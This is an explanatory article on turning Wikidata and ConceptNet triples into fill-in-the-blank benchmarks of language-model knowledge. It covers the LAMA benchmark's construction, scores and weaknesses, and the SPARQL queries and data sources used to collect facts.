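# Building cloze-style benchmarks for language-model knowledge from Wikidata and ConceptNet triples

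## How does a knowledge-base triple become a fill-in-the-blank question?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict words from other words. It can finish many sentences correctly, including sentences that need a fact. For example, a decent model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". A cloze-style benchmark counts how many such facts a model can supply. Its builders take facts from a knowledge base (a database of facts that a computer can look up), turn each one into a sentence with a word missing, and check what the model puts in the gap. Wilson Taylor coined the term "cloze" in 1953 for a test of how readable a text is, in which people had to restore words that he had deleted.

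### Triples, and two places to get them

Each fact is a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object, in that order, so (Uganda, capital, Kampala) means that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. Most of the benchmarks take their triples from Wikidata or ConceptNet, which hold quite different kinds of facts.

Wikidata is a sister project of Wikipedia, and anyone may edit it. It opened in October 2012 and by October 2026 held more than 123 million entries, most of them for particular people, places, works and concepts. Each entry has a number that starts with Q (Q42 is the writer Douglas Adams), and each relation has a number that starts with P (P36 is "capital"). Wikidata calls the subject of a triple an "item", the relation a "property" and the object a "value", according to the glossary of Library Carpentry, a training project for librarians. Two benchmarks may give a relation different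 names, but if both use P36, they cover the same relation. *BEAR* (2024), which introduced one of the later benchmarks, relies on these P-numbers for comparisons with earlier ones.

A Wikidata entry often holds more information than a triple can. The population of Rome, for instance, comes with a year, a method of estimation and a source, all of which the triple omits. These omissions matter for populations but rarely for capitals.

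ConceptNet is a collection of everyday knowledge. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) gives the example (dog, HasA, tail). Other relations cover what things are for (a car is used for driving) and what they are part of (a wheel is part of a car). Much of this knowledge came from Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected from the public the most basic things a person knows. It is a minority of ConceptNet, since about 18 million of the roughly 21 million links in version 5.5 come from the dictionary Wiktionary.

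Wikidata and ConceptNet also differ in what an entry represents. Wikidata has separate entries for Elvis Presley the singer and the album *Elvis Presley*, so an object's meaning is fixed, but the benchmark builder has to choose a name for it. ConceptNet's entries are words and phrases, so its objects are easy to put in a sentence, but their meaning can be ambiguous because "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb can share an entry.

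### How a model fills a blank

Language models work on tokens, each of which is a whole word or a piece of one. Most English tokens are roughly words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and can predict only tokens on that list.

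A causal language model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and generates text by doing this repeatedly. The GPT models are causal, as are most of the language models now in use. A masked language model predicts a missing token from the words on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) trained the best-known masked model, BERT, on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a special token that marks a blank, and trained the network to recover the originals. A cloze question therefore has the same form as most of BERT's training exercises.

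Learning to predict the next word can also teach a model facts. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a text that begins "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model can tell from grammar that a name should follow, but to predict which name, it needs some information about who wrote the book. Training rewards better predictions, so over billions of words it also rewards learning facts like this one.

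At the blank, the network computes a score $u_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$, which in BERT's case means about 30,000 scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_{w \in V} e^{u_w}}$$

The probabilities are all above zero and add up to one. Masked and causal models share this last step, but they compute the scores from different text. For a blank at position $i$ in a sentence of $N$ tokens, a masked model gives $P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, w_{i+1}, \dots, w_N)$ and a causal model gives only $P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$.

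The position of the blank matters. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), the paper that started this line of work, includes the sentence "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265." A masked model can use the year to fill the blank. A causal model sees only the words before the blank, so a template meant for both kinds of model should end with the blank.

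### One question from start to finish

Take (Uganda, capital, Kampala). Somebody first has to write a template for the relation, which is a sentence pattern with a slot [X] for the subject and a slot [Y] for the object. For P36, the template in *DLAMA* (2023), a benchmark of facts from different cultures, is "The capital of [X] is [Y]." With Uganda in the first slot and a blank in the second, this becomes:

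> The capital of Uganda is ___.

The model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a script sorts them. The top of the list might look like this, with numbers invented for the example:

| Rank | Token | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nairobi | 0.34 |
| 2 | Kampala | 0.29 |
| 3 | Entebbe | 0.11 |
| 4 | Kigali | 0.06 |
| 5 | Uganda | 0.04 |
| 6 and below | all other tokens together | 0.16 |

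The usual score is precision at k, or P@k. For a single question, it is 1 if the correct object is among the model's top k tokens and 0 otherwise. Kampala is second, so this question scores 0 under P@1 and 1 under P@5. Only the rank counts, so the P@5 score would still be 1 if Kampala had a probability of 0.05, as long as it stayed in the top five.

For a set of $n$ questions, P@k is the average:

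$$\text{P@}k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{rank}(o_i) \le k]$$

Here $o_i$ is the correct object of question $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the correct objects of four questions rank second, first, first and seventh, P@1 is 0.5 and P@5 is 0.75. (In search-engine evaluation, "precision at k" instead means the share of the top k results that are relevant.) Petroni and colleagues compute P@k for each relation and then average over relations, so a relation with 50 questions counts as much as one with 1,000.

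Near misses like the invented one do happen. When Petroni and colleagues gave the larger version of BERT the sentence "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", the model ranked Rome first and Florence second, with log-probabilities that agree to one decimal place. The correct answer is Florence, so the prediction counts as a failure under P@1.

The Uganda example works only if "Kampala" is a single token. If a model's vocabulary splits the word into several tokens, one blank cannot hold it, and the builder must drop the question or score it another way.

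Converting a triple into a sentence also loses information. *DLAMA*'s template list uses "[X] is located in [Y]." for both P17 (country) and P30 (continent). "Kampala is located in ___" can therefore be correctly completed with either Uganda or Africa, and the sentence doesn't specify which answer the builder intended.

### What "knowing" means here

To run such a test, a researcher needs a definition of knowledge that a script can check. The one that Petroni and colleagues chose is thin. A model knows a fact, on their definition, if it can predict the object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) attaches the k to the knowing: a model knows that Tiger Woods is 45 "@3" if "45" is among its top three tokens for "Tiger Woods is ___ years old". (In 2021 he was. A model that gives his present age now would fail that question.)

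We ordinarily expect someone who knows a fact to do more than complete one sentence correctly. If someone could tell you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, but not which country Kampala is the capital of, you would probably suspect that they had just learned a phrase. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) raises similar doubts about the cloze definition. Models can give different answers to sentences that mean the same thing, so perhaps a model should count as knowing a fact only if it gets every paraphrase right. Perhaps it should have to get related facts right too. For example, it is unclear whether a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. In a survey for the same paper, philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions of knowledge.

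The model should also arrive at its answer by understanding the sentence. Petroni and colleagues themselves warn that BERT may have learned only that certain names tend to appear together.

They also argue that their scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, because a model that fails on one template might succeed on another. That seems right for the thin definition, but it does not hold for the stronger ones. If the model gets some answers right only because the names appear together in the training text, a score of 30% could be too high as a measure of knowledge in the stricter sense, and rewording the templates would not fix that.

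### One answer or many

How much a right answer is worth depends on the shape of the relation, for which the literature has three labels:

- **1-to-1**: each subject has one object, and no other subject shares it. Countries and their capitals are the standard case.
- **N-to-1**: many subjects share an object, but each subject has only one. Place of birth is like this, since a great many people were born in Paris and each of them was born in one place.
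- **N-to-M**: subjects share objects and may also have several. Kenya has diplomatic relations with many countries, and each of those has relations with many others.

The labels describe how a relation usually behaves, and there are exceptions. South Africa, for example, has three capitals. Wikidata has a rule that P36 (capital) should have a single value, but an editor who breaks it only gets a warning.

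A model can gain a lot on an N-to-1 relation by giving the same answer every time. If it outputs "Africa" whenever a question asks for a country's continent, it will be right for 54 of the 193 members of the United Nations, or 28%, without having learned anything about them. Repeating one answer gains almost nothing on a 1-to-1 relation such as a country's capital, because "Kampala" is right for only one country. A P@1 of 28% would therefore be impressive for capitals, but for continents it would be no better than always answering "Africa".

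A different problem with N-to-M relations is that the answer key may omit correct answers. Petroni and colleagues test the sentence "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", from a triple whose object is Uganda. BERT ranked India first and Uganda second. India is also correct, so a benchmark needs a rule for handling such answers.

### Why researchers wanted such tests

By 2019, models like BERT were known to do well on many language tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task, but it was unclear what they had learned beforehand. Fine-tuning makes this hard to tell, since the extra examples can teach the model some of the answers. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, lists such overlap between training and test questions among the risks of adapting a model before testing it. A cloze question needs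 no fine-tuning because filling in a missing word is a task the model already does.

Engineers usually fill a knowledge base from ordinary text by chaining several programs together. One finds the names, another works out which person or place each name refers to, and another extracts the relation between them. Many of these programs need labelled examples, and a mistake early in the chain causes errors in later steps. Petroni and colleagues wondered whether one could instead query the language model directly, without designing a fixed list of relations in advance. To judge whether this was plausible, researchers first had to measure how many facts the models held.

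The tests also take little work to build. A person writes one template per relation, and the knowledge base supplies the rest, including the answers. In LAMA, the benchmark in the 2019 paper, 41 templates produced 34,039 questions from Wikidata, and a script can mark them all. The same questions also suit very different systems. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, lists uses of hand-written templates on systems ranging from simple word vectors, which serve as a control, to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

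Because every question belongs to a relation, researchers can score a model on each relation separately. These scores can show that a model does well on capitals but very poorly on dates of birth, which an average over all questions would hide. They also give researchers some idea of where to look for the reason.

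## How was the LAMA benchmark built, and what did it find?

Petroni and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and University College London released LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) in 2019. They wanted to measure how many facts existing models held and compare the models with a knowledge base that ordinary software extracts from text. The models are now outdated (the largest had 340 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts in training), but much of the later work reuses LAMA's questions or tries to fix them.

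### Where the questions came from

| Source | Relations | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 3 | 5,527 | Peter F. Martin (born ___). |
| T-REx | 41 | 34,039 | The official language of Mauritius is ___. |
| ConceptNet | 16 | 11,458 | Ravens can ___. |
| SQuAD | none | 305 | The theory of relativity was developed by ___. |

Google-RE is a Google collection of about 60,000 facts extracted by hand from Wikipedia. In one record, shown on LAMA's Hugging Face page, five raters agreed that a Wikipedia passage gives 1941 as the birth year of Peter F. Martin, a Rhode Island politician. LAMA keeps three of Google-RE's five relations (place of birth, date of birth and place of death) and omits the other two because most of their objects are several tokens long.

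SQuAD is a reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages. Petroni and colleagues picked 305 questions that make sense without the passage and rewrote each as a cloze sentence. Some of these sentences have many correct answers. *BERTnesia* (2020), an investigation of how BERT gains and loses knowledge, gives the example "Nathan Alterman was a ___", which many nouns would complete truthfully. The ConceptNet questions use sentences from Open Mind Common Sense instead of templates.

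T-REx supplies about two thirds of the questions, and all of those that come from Wikidata.

### How T-REx matched triples with sentences

T-REx was not made for testing language models. Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, in *T-REx* (2018), wanted training data for programs that extract relations from text, so they needed sentences paired with the triples that those sentences express. They started from the opening sections of 4.6 million English Wikipedia articles and from 144 million Wikidata triples. Their software found the names in each text, linked each name to its entry, recognised dates, and worked out which pronouns referred to the subject of the article. It then paired sentences with triples under three alternative rules:

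- **AllEnt** accepts a triple if its subject and object both occur in the sentence, counting pronouns. It produced 11.1 million pairs.
- **SPO** also requires words in the sentence that match the name of the relation or one of its aliases. It produced 1.2 million pairs.
- **NoSub** assumes that a sentence is about the subject of its article, even if it doesn't mention that subject. One end of the triple must be the article's subject, and only the other end has to occur in the sentence. It produced 5.2 million pairs.

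The first rule, AllEnt, can easily pair a sentence with a triple that the sentence doesn't support. For example, one sentence in a sample text about David Bowie gives his place of birth, in London, and names his parents. AllEnt pairs it with a triple stating that his mother, Margaret Mary, died in London, because the sentence contains both names, even though it doesn't mention her death.

To measure the errors, Elsahar and colleagues had at least five crowd workers judge each of 2,600 pairs. The workers accepted 97.8% of the NoSub pairs, 95.7% of the SPO pairs and 88% of the AllEnt pairs. For the relation "shares border with", only 14% of the AllEnt pairs were right. Petroni and colleagues quote 97.8% as the accuracy of the alignment, but that figure applies only to NoSub, the most accurate rule.

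Even NoSub makes mistakes. The project page of *T-REx* shows a sample record that pairs (Andorra, official language, Catalan) with the first sentence of the article on Andorra. That sentence mentions Catalan only in a bracket that gives the country's name in that language. The sentence about the official language comes later.

These errors matter less for LAMA's questions than for the relation extractor that served as a baseline, because the extractor had to read the sentences. LAMA builds its questions from templates rather than from the sentences, and pairing a Wikidata triple with the wrong sentence doesn't make the triple false.

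### The design choices

For each relation, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand, which is why they call their scores a lower bound.

LAMA blanks out only the object of each triple. Subjects can be tested the same way by reversing the relation ("contains" becomes "contained by"), which turns subjects into objects. Questions about the relation itself would be much harder to score. If the blank stands between "Dante" and "Florence", then "was born in", "came from" and "was a native of" are all reasonable answers, and there is no obvious way to decide which wordings to accept.

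Every object also had to be a single token. Getting a longer answer requires choosing several settings, such as how many partial answers the search keeps and how it corrects for length, and the score would then depend partly on those settings. In 2019 there was also no settled way to get longer answers from masked models.

Finally, Petroni and colleagues had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models' vocabularies shared. ELMo's full vocabulary has about 800,000 tokens, and BERT's has about 30,000. Ranking the right token first is harder with more candidates, so a comparison using full vocabularies would have favoured BERT.

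This makes the comparison fairer but ties the test to a particular set of models. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) had to drop about 15% of the questions to add RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with a different vocabulary. They warned readers not to compare RoBERTa's scores directly with BERT's. *GPT Understands, Too* (2021) likewise cut the T-REx part to about 29,000 questions whose answers were in both GPT's and BERT's vocabularies.

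### The models and the baselines

The study tested six models: two sizes of BERT, two versions of ELMo (which combines a network that reads forwards with one that reads backwards), and two causal models, Transformer-XL and fairseq-fconv. It left out GPT-2 because OpenAI had released only a small version, which did very badly on a different set of questions.

The causal models were at a disadvantage because they had trained on 103 million words, against BERT's 3.3 billion, and because some templates continue after the blank, as in "Paul Toungui is a ___ by profession". As Petroni and colleagues say, the results compare ready-made models, not the designs behind them.

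The simplest comparison for the 32% score is the frequency baseline, which ranks the possible answers by how often they occur as objects of the relation in the test itself. Its first guess is therefore the same for every subject. No model that always gives one answer per relation can beat this baseline, because it uses the test answers to pick the most common one.

The second baseline represents the traditional way of building a knowledge base. Petroni and colleagues took a relation extractor by Sorokin and Gurevych, trained on Wikipedia sentences labelled with Wikidata relations, and used it to extract triples from the sentences paired with the test facts in T-REx or Google-RE. To answer a question, they looked up the subject among these triples and ranked the objects by the extractor's confidence.

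It is difficult to recognise when a name in a sentence and an entry in the test refer to the same thing. One version of the baseline accepted only exact matches between names. The other used an "oracle" with access to the right answer. Suppose the test fact is (Dante, born in, Florence), and the extractor wrongly extracts from the paired sentence that Virgil was born in Rome. The oracle replaces Virgil with Dante and Rome with Florence, and the answer counts as correct, so the extractor only has to identify that the sentence is about a birthplace.

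The baseline for the SQuAD questions was DrQA, a trained question-answering system that searches Wikipedia for relevant articles and extracts an answer from them.

### The scores

The table gives P@1 in percent, averaged over relations.

| Questions | Frequency | Extractor, exact names | Extractor, oracle | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 4.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
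| T-REx, all | 22.0 | 6.1 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| T-REx, 1-to-1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, N-to-1 | 23.9 | 5.4 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, N-to-M | 22.0 | 7.7 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |

BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT models, came within two points of the oracle extractor on T-REx and beat it on Google-RE. This main result surprised people because nobody had trained BERT to store facts. The extractor was given the relevant sentences, and an oracle corrected the names it extracted. Without the oracle, it scored only 6.1 on T-REx. In case BERT had benefited from training on more text, Petroni and colleagues also gave the extractor another 103 million words of Wikipedia, but saw no significant change.

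On T-REx as a whole, BERT-large beats the frequency baseline by only about ten points. The other four models all score below the baseline, and Transformer-XL comes closest to it with 18.3.

BERT-large's lead over the frequency baseline, which repeats one answer per relation, also varies a lot by type of relation. It is more than 70 points for 1-to-1 relations, about ten for N-to-1 and only about two for the 16 N-to-M relations. The only 1-to-1 relations are "capital" and "capital of", so BERT-large's score of 74.5 on that type is a score for capitals. Without those two relations, BERT-large would average about 30.1 on T-REx and the baseline about 23.1. Some of BERT-large's "errors" on N-to-M relations were correct answers missing from the key.

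The Google-RE average also combines very different scores. BERT-large scored 16.1 on places of birth and 14.0 on places of death, but 1.4 on dates of birth, where the frequency baseline scored 1.9. In 2020, Petroni and colleagues put the matching Wikipedia passage before each question, and BERT-large's score on birth dates rose from 1.4 to 98.1. The model could fill in years when the passage supplied them, but it had not retained the dates from its training text. Adding passages also raised its T-REx score from 32.3 to 62.6.

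On the SQuAD questions, BERT-large scored 17.4 and DrQA scored 37.5. The gap was much smaller under P@10, where BERT-large scored 57.1 and DrQA 63.5. On T-REx, the right answer was among BERT's top ten tokens about 60% of the time.

### What BERT-large guessed

Here are three of the T-REx predictions that Petroni and colleagues print, with the five most probable tokens in order.

| Question | Answer key | BERT-large |
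|---|---|---|
| The native language of Mammootty is ___. | Malayalam | Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu, English, Hindi |
| Gordon Scholes is a member of the ___ political party. | Labor | Labour, Conservative, Green, Liberal, Labor |
| JDK is developed by ___. | Oracle | IBM, Intel, Microsoft, HP, Nokia |

The first answer is right, and a model that always gave the most common answer, French, would have missed it. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), which searched for better templates, found that French is the answer to more than half of the native-language questions. But Mammootty is an Indian film actor, and the model may have guessed the answer from his name alone.

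The second is a near miss caused by spelling. Scholes was an Australian politician, and the Australian party spells its name "Labor". BERT-large ranked the British spelling, "Labour", first and the Australian one fifth, so the question scores 0 under P@1, although most people would say the answer was essentially right.

The third is plainly wrong, but every guess is a technology company. (The JDK is a kit for writing programs in Java.) Petroni and colleagues found that even when BERT-large missed the object, it usually produced something of the right kind. So a model can get the kind of answer right from the template, even if it has learned nothing about the particular subject.

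### Which facts it got right

Petroni and colleagues also checked which properties of a question correlated with a correct answer. The best predictor was BERT-large's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to its first guess. The correlation was 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. They call this strong, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Similarity between the word vectors of the subject and object, a measure of how alike the contexts of two words are, had a correlation of 0.31.

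Success had a correlation of 0.20 with how often the object occurs in the training text, and of about zero (−0.05) with how often the subject occurs. This fits better with a model that favours common answers than with one that learns facts from text about their subjects, which should do better on people and places that appear more often. The correlations are too weak to show which explanation is right, and they pool relations that differ in many other ways.

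In another test, Petroni and colleagues took up to 100 facts per relation and blanked out the object in ten Wikipedia sentences for each fact. The two BERT models and the version of ELMo trained on more text ranked the missing object most consistently across sentences. These models were also the most likely to have been trained on those sentences, so memorization may partly explain their consistency.

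The same worry applies to the main results. BERT was probably trained on the Wikipedia sentences behind the Google-RE facts, so Petroni and colleagues warn that it may only have learned which names occur together. LAMA cannot distinguish this from understanding, because both produce the same top-ranked token.

### How T-REx came to stand for LAMA

According to *BEAR*, work after 2019 mostly used T-REx and left out LAMA's other three sources. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* justifies this choice by noting that T-REx has 41 relations and Google-RE only three. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021), a study of automatically learned templates, follows earlier papers in using T-REx. A "LAMA score" from these years is therefore usually a T-REx score, and does not measure knowledge of common sense or dates of birth.

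Anyone who downloads the data should also know that the published counts disagree.

| Source | Petroni and colleagues | *BERTnesia* | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 5,528 | 6,106 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 34,017 | 1,304,391 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 12,514 | 29,774 |
| SQuAD | 305 | 305 | 305 |

The figure of 1.3 million for T-REx probably counts many facts more than once. Each row in that version contains a Wikipedia sentence with the object blanked out, so a fact that T-REx paired with many sentences would fill many rows. A second version, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for LAMA*, has only the templates and again lists 34,039 facts. It also adds an ordinary question for each relation ("Where was [X] founded?"), for models that do not fill blanks.

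Narrowing to T-REx also limited the subjects to those with a Wikipedia page. Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) removed that restriction in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*. They kept LAMA's 41 relations and templates but drew almost four million facts at random from Wikidata. They sorted BERT's answers by confidence, kept them from the top down for as long as 90% were correct, and measured what share of all the facts this recovered. The share fell from 81% on LAMA to 0.6% on the new sample for "capital of" and from 86% to 3% for "produced by", but only from 68% to 61% for native languages.

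Some of this drop follows from the design. Nearly half of the objects in the new sample take more than one token, and BERT cannot fit those in a single blank. LAMA had removed all such facts. This could explain an average fall of about half, but it could explain one relation's fall from 81% to 0.6% only if almost all of that relation's answers took more than one token. Much of the rest is probably because the new subjects are obscure.

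## How are facts and entities collected from Wikidata?

Veseli and colleagues' random sample showed how much a result can depend on which facts a benchmark builder collects. A Wikidata query of about a dozen lines returns every country with its capital. The harder part is getting names that people use, leaving out expired facts, and creating a file that somebody else could reproduce.

### What a Wikidata entry contains

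Wikidata's editors write statements, which have a property and a value but can also carry dates, sources and a rank. These are the parts that a benchmark builder needs:

| Part | What it is | Example | In a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | The entry for one thing | Uganda | `wd:Q1036` |
| Property | The relation | capital | `wdt:P36` or `p:P36` |
| Statement | A property and value, with everything attached to them | Nigeria's capital is Abuja | `p:P36`, then `ps:P36` for the value |
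| Qualifier | A detail about one statement | end date | `pq:P582` |
| Rank | Preferred, normal or deprecated | preferred | `wikibase:rank` |
| Label | The main name in one language | United States | `rdfs:label` |
| Alias | Another name in that language | US | `skos:altLabel` |
| Sitelink | A link to a page about the item on Wikipedia or a sister site | the French article on Uganda | `schema:about` |

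Editors can use ranks and qualifiers to record how a fact has changed. For example, Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in 1991. An editor can record both cities, give the Lagos statement an end date as a qualifier, and rank the Abuja statement "preferred". Most statements have the rank "normal". Editors use "deprecated" for statements they know are wrong but want to keep on record, often so that nobody adds them again.

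Wikidata also offers a simplified "truthy" version of its statements, which is the form closest to a plain triple. *Benchmarking SPARQL Engines on Wikidata Queries* (Patel-Schneider, 2025) explains that this version drops all deprecated statements, and drops normal ones if the same item has a preferred statement for the same property. It also removes qualifiers, including dates.

If an editor has ranked Abuja as the preferred value for Nigeria's capital, the truthy form contains only Abuja. But if the statements for Abuja and Lagos both have normal rank, it contains both cities without dates, so Lagos looks like a current capital. The truthy form also leaves out correct answers when an item has three equally good values and an editor marks only one as preferred.

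Labels cause a different problem because they do not have to be unique. The country of Georgia and the US state of Georgia are separate items with the same English label. A query for countries returns only the country, whose capital is Tbilisi, but the template produces "The capital of Georgia is ___", for which "Atlanta" is also correct. A builder can find such cases by searching for other well-known items with the same label, and then drop them or reword the question.

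### A query for countries and capitals

A SPARQL query describes a pattern of triples in which variables, marked with a question mark, stand for the unknown parts. The database returns every combination of values that fits the pattern. This query lists sovereign states with their capitals, English labels and number of Wikipedia articles:

```sparql
SELECT ?country ?countryName ?capital ?capitalName
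       (COUNT(DISTINCT ?article) AS ?wikipedias)
WHERE {
  ?country wdt:P31 wd:Q3624078 .
  ?country wdt:P36 ?capital .
  ?country rdfs:label ?countryName .
  FILTER(LANG(?countryName) = "en")
  ?capital rdfs:label ?capitalName .
  FILTER(LANG(?capitalName) = "en")
  ?article schema:about ?country .
  ?article schema:isPartOf/wikibase:wikiGroup "wikipedia" .
}
GROUP BY ?country ?countryName ?capital ?capitalName
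ORDER BY DESC(?wikipedias)
```

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `SELECT` and the line below | Name the columns of the result. The last column counts the different articles found for each country. |
| `WHERE {` | Opens the pattern, which the closing brace ends. |
| `wdt:P31 wd:Q3624078` | Keeps items whose "instance of" (P31) value is "sovereign state" (Q3624078). |
| `wdt:P36 ?capital` | Finds each state's capital. The prefix `wdt:` selects the truthy form. |
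| The two `rdfs:label` lines | Fetch the names of the state and the capital, in all languages. |
| The two `FILTER` lines | Keep only the English names. |
| `schema:about` | Finds pages about the state on Wikipedia and its sister sites. |
| `schema:isPartOf/wikibase:wikiGroup` | Keeps only the pages on some language's Wikipedia. |
| `GROUP BY` | Produces one row for each pair of state and capital. |
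| `ORDER BY DESC` | Puts the states with the most Wikipedia articles first. |

Many scripts use the ready-made count `wikibase:sitelinks` instead of the two article lines. This makes the query shorter, but the count includes links to sister sites such as Wikivoyage.

The first query has three weaknesses. It cannot see end dates, it returns no aliases, and it loses any country or capital without a label marked as English. That last problem is growing more likely because Wikidata also has a language code, "mul", for a default name that serves many languages. An editor can enter "Kampala" once under "mul" and leave the English label empty. A longer query deals with all three:

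```sparql
SELECT ?country ?countryName ?capital ?capitalName
       (COUNT(DISTINCT ?article) AS ?wikipedias)
       (GROUP_CONCAT(DISTINCT ?alias; SEPARATOR="|") AS ?aliases)
WHERE {
  ?country wdt:P31 wd:Q3624078 .
  ?country p:P36 ?statement .
  ?statement a wikibase:BestRank .
  ?statement ps:P36 ?capital .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?statement pq:P582 ?ended . }
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?country wdt:P576 ?dissolved . }
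  ?article schema:about ?country .
  ?article schema:isPartOf/wikibase:wikiGroup "wikipedia" .
  OPTIONAL { ?country rdfs:label ?countryEn .
             FILTER(LANG(?countryEn) = "en") }
  OPTIONAL { ?country rdfs:label ?countryMul .
             FILTER(LANG(?countryMul) = "mul") }
  BIND(COALESCE(?countryEn, ?countryMul) AS ?countryName)
  OPTIONAL { ?capital rdfs:label ?capitalEn .
             FILTER(LANG(?capitalEn) = "en") }
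  OPTIONAL { ?capital rdfs:label ?capitalMul .
             FILTER(LANG(?capitalMul) = "mul") }
  BIND(COALESCE(?capitalEn, ?capitalMul) AS ?capitalName)
  OPTIONAL { ?capital skos:altLabel ?alias .
             FILTER(LANG(?alias) IN ("en", "mul")) }
}
GROUP BY ?country ?countryName ?capital ?capitalName
ORDER BY DESC(?wikipedias)
```

The `p:P36` line now matches the whole statement, and `ps:P36` takes the capital from it. Between them, `a wikibase:BestRank` keeps the same statements that the truthy form would. The first `FILTER NOT EXISTS` drops statements with an end date (P582), and the second drops states with a date of dissolution (P576), such as a country that has since split up.

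`OPTIONAL` fetches a value if one exists and keeps the row either way. `COALESCE` picks the English label if it exists and otherwise the "mul" label, and `BIND` stores the result. The last `OPTIONAL` collects the capital's aliases, which `GROUP_CONCAT` joins into one cell, separated by vertical bars. The count needs `DISTINCT` because each article now appears once for every alias. Without it, a country whose capital has ten aliases would have each of its articles counted ten times.

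Both queries are valid SPARQL 1.1, the current standard, once the script declares the prefixes, but they may still return bad results. If the list has far fewer than 193 rows, the number of UN members, some countries are missing, perhaps because editors gave another "instance of" value a higher rank. Somewhat more than 193 rows is normal, because a country with several capitals has several rows.

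For another relation, the builder changes the property and the class. Using `wdt:P31` alone misses many entities in some classes, such as cities that editors file under narrower classes like "port city". The path `wdt:P31/wdt:P279*` finds these by also following "subclass of" links (P279), but the query can be slow for a large class.

### Ways to get the data

The public query service is the quickest way to get a few thousand facts. According to *Observations on automated client-side query federation over Wikidata SPARQL endpoints* (Hanski, Crum and Taelman, 2025), the service limits each query to 60 seconds and each user to 60 seconds of processing time per minute, so sending several slow queries at once doesn't get around these limits.

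Large results can also break off partway through. A staff member explains on *Report a technical problem/WDQS and Search*, a public Wikidata help page, that the query service sends results as it finds them. It therefore reports success before it has finished, and if it then runs out of time or memory, the file ends early. One user's script failed this way after more than 720,000 lines while listing the subclasses of "sculpture". The user repeated the query over two days and never saw the error again.

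The staff member advised waiting and retrying. A JSON file that breaks off causes an error when a script reads it, but a CSV file can look complete with half its rows missing. It is safer to count the expected rows with a separate query and compare that number with the rows in the file.

Anyone can download a dump, which is a complete copy of Wikidata, and process it without a time limit. New dumps appear weekly. According to Patel-Schneider, the full version had about 20 billion triples in October 2024 and took up more than 850 GB uncompressed. A script can read the file once and keep only the relations it needs, without a database. This suits a benchmark with many relations or a large random sample. The smaller truthy dump is enough for places of birth, but it has no end dates, so it is a poor source for capitals or football clubs, which can change.

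A builder who wants to run many complicated queries can load a Wikidata dump into their own database. Fahl, Holzheim and colleagues (2022), in *Getting and hosting your own copy of Wikidata*, did this with a used €400 server and a €350 disk. Their fastest load, with a program called QLever, took 22 hours. They estimated that another program would have needed almost half a year on an ordinary spinning disk. They considered a full day per update prohibitive for keeping a personal copy current, but a benchmark needs only one load.

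A collection that pairs facts with sentences, such as T-REx, is the right choice when the test also needs text, for instance to put a passage before the question. However, its facts are only as current as the collection, so T-REx has none from after 2018.

Whichever collection method they use, builders should work from a dated snapshot of Wikidata. The query service picks up most edits within seconds, so the same query run a month later may produce different questions and answer keys, and a model's score could change even though the model hasn't. Langlais (2026), in *Wikidata Search Traces*, used a snapshot for questions that describe an entity instead of naming it, and checked that each description fitted only one entity. On the live Wikidata, a later edit could make a description fit a second entity.

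The snapshot date also helps readers interpret the score, because a model cannot have learned about changes made after its training text ends. Query service users can make a snapshot by saving the raw results with the query, the date and the name of the service. The file should keep the Q-numbers as well as the labels, since editors can rename items.

### How the query service is changing

The official query service runs on a database program called Blazegraph. By 2018 the service was answering more than 100 million queries a month, according to *Getting the Most out of Wikidata* (Malyshev et al., 2018). Amazon acquired the Blazegraph project that year, and nobody has maintained it since. Meanwhile, Wikidata has kept growing by a billion triples a year, according to its page *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*. Rebuilding the database from a dump took one to two months, partly because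 the process could crash and have to start again.

On 9 May 2025, Wikimedia split the Wikidata Query Service in two. Scholarly articles, theses and similar works went to a new "scholarly graph", and everything else stayed in the "main graph". Lubiana, Rasberry and Mietchen (2025), in *The Wikidata Query Service Split and its Impact on the Scholarly Graph*, count about 77 million items in the main graph and 45 million in the scholarly one. Capitals, birthplaces and most other common benchmark relations are unaffected. A script that looks up who wrote a particular paper now has to query the scholarly graph, and to get the author's name as well, it has to combine the two graphs.

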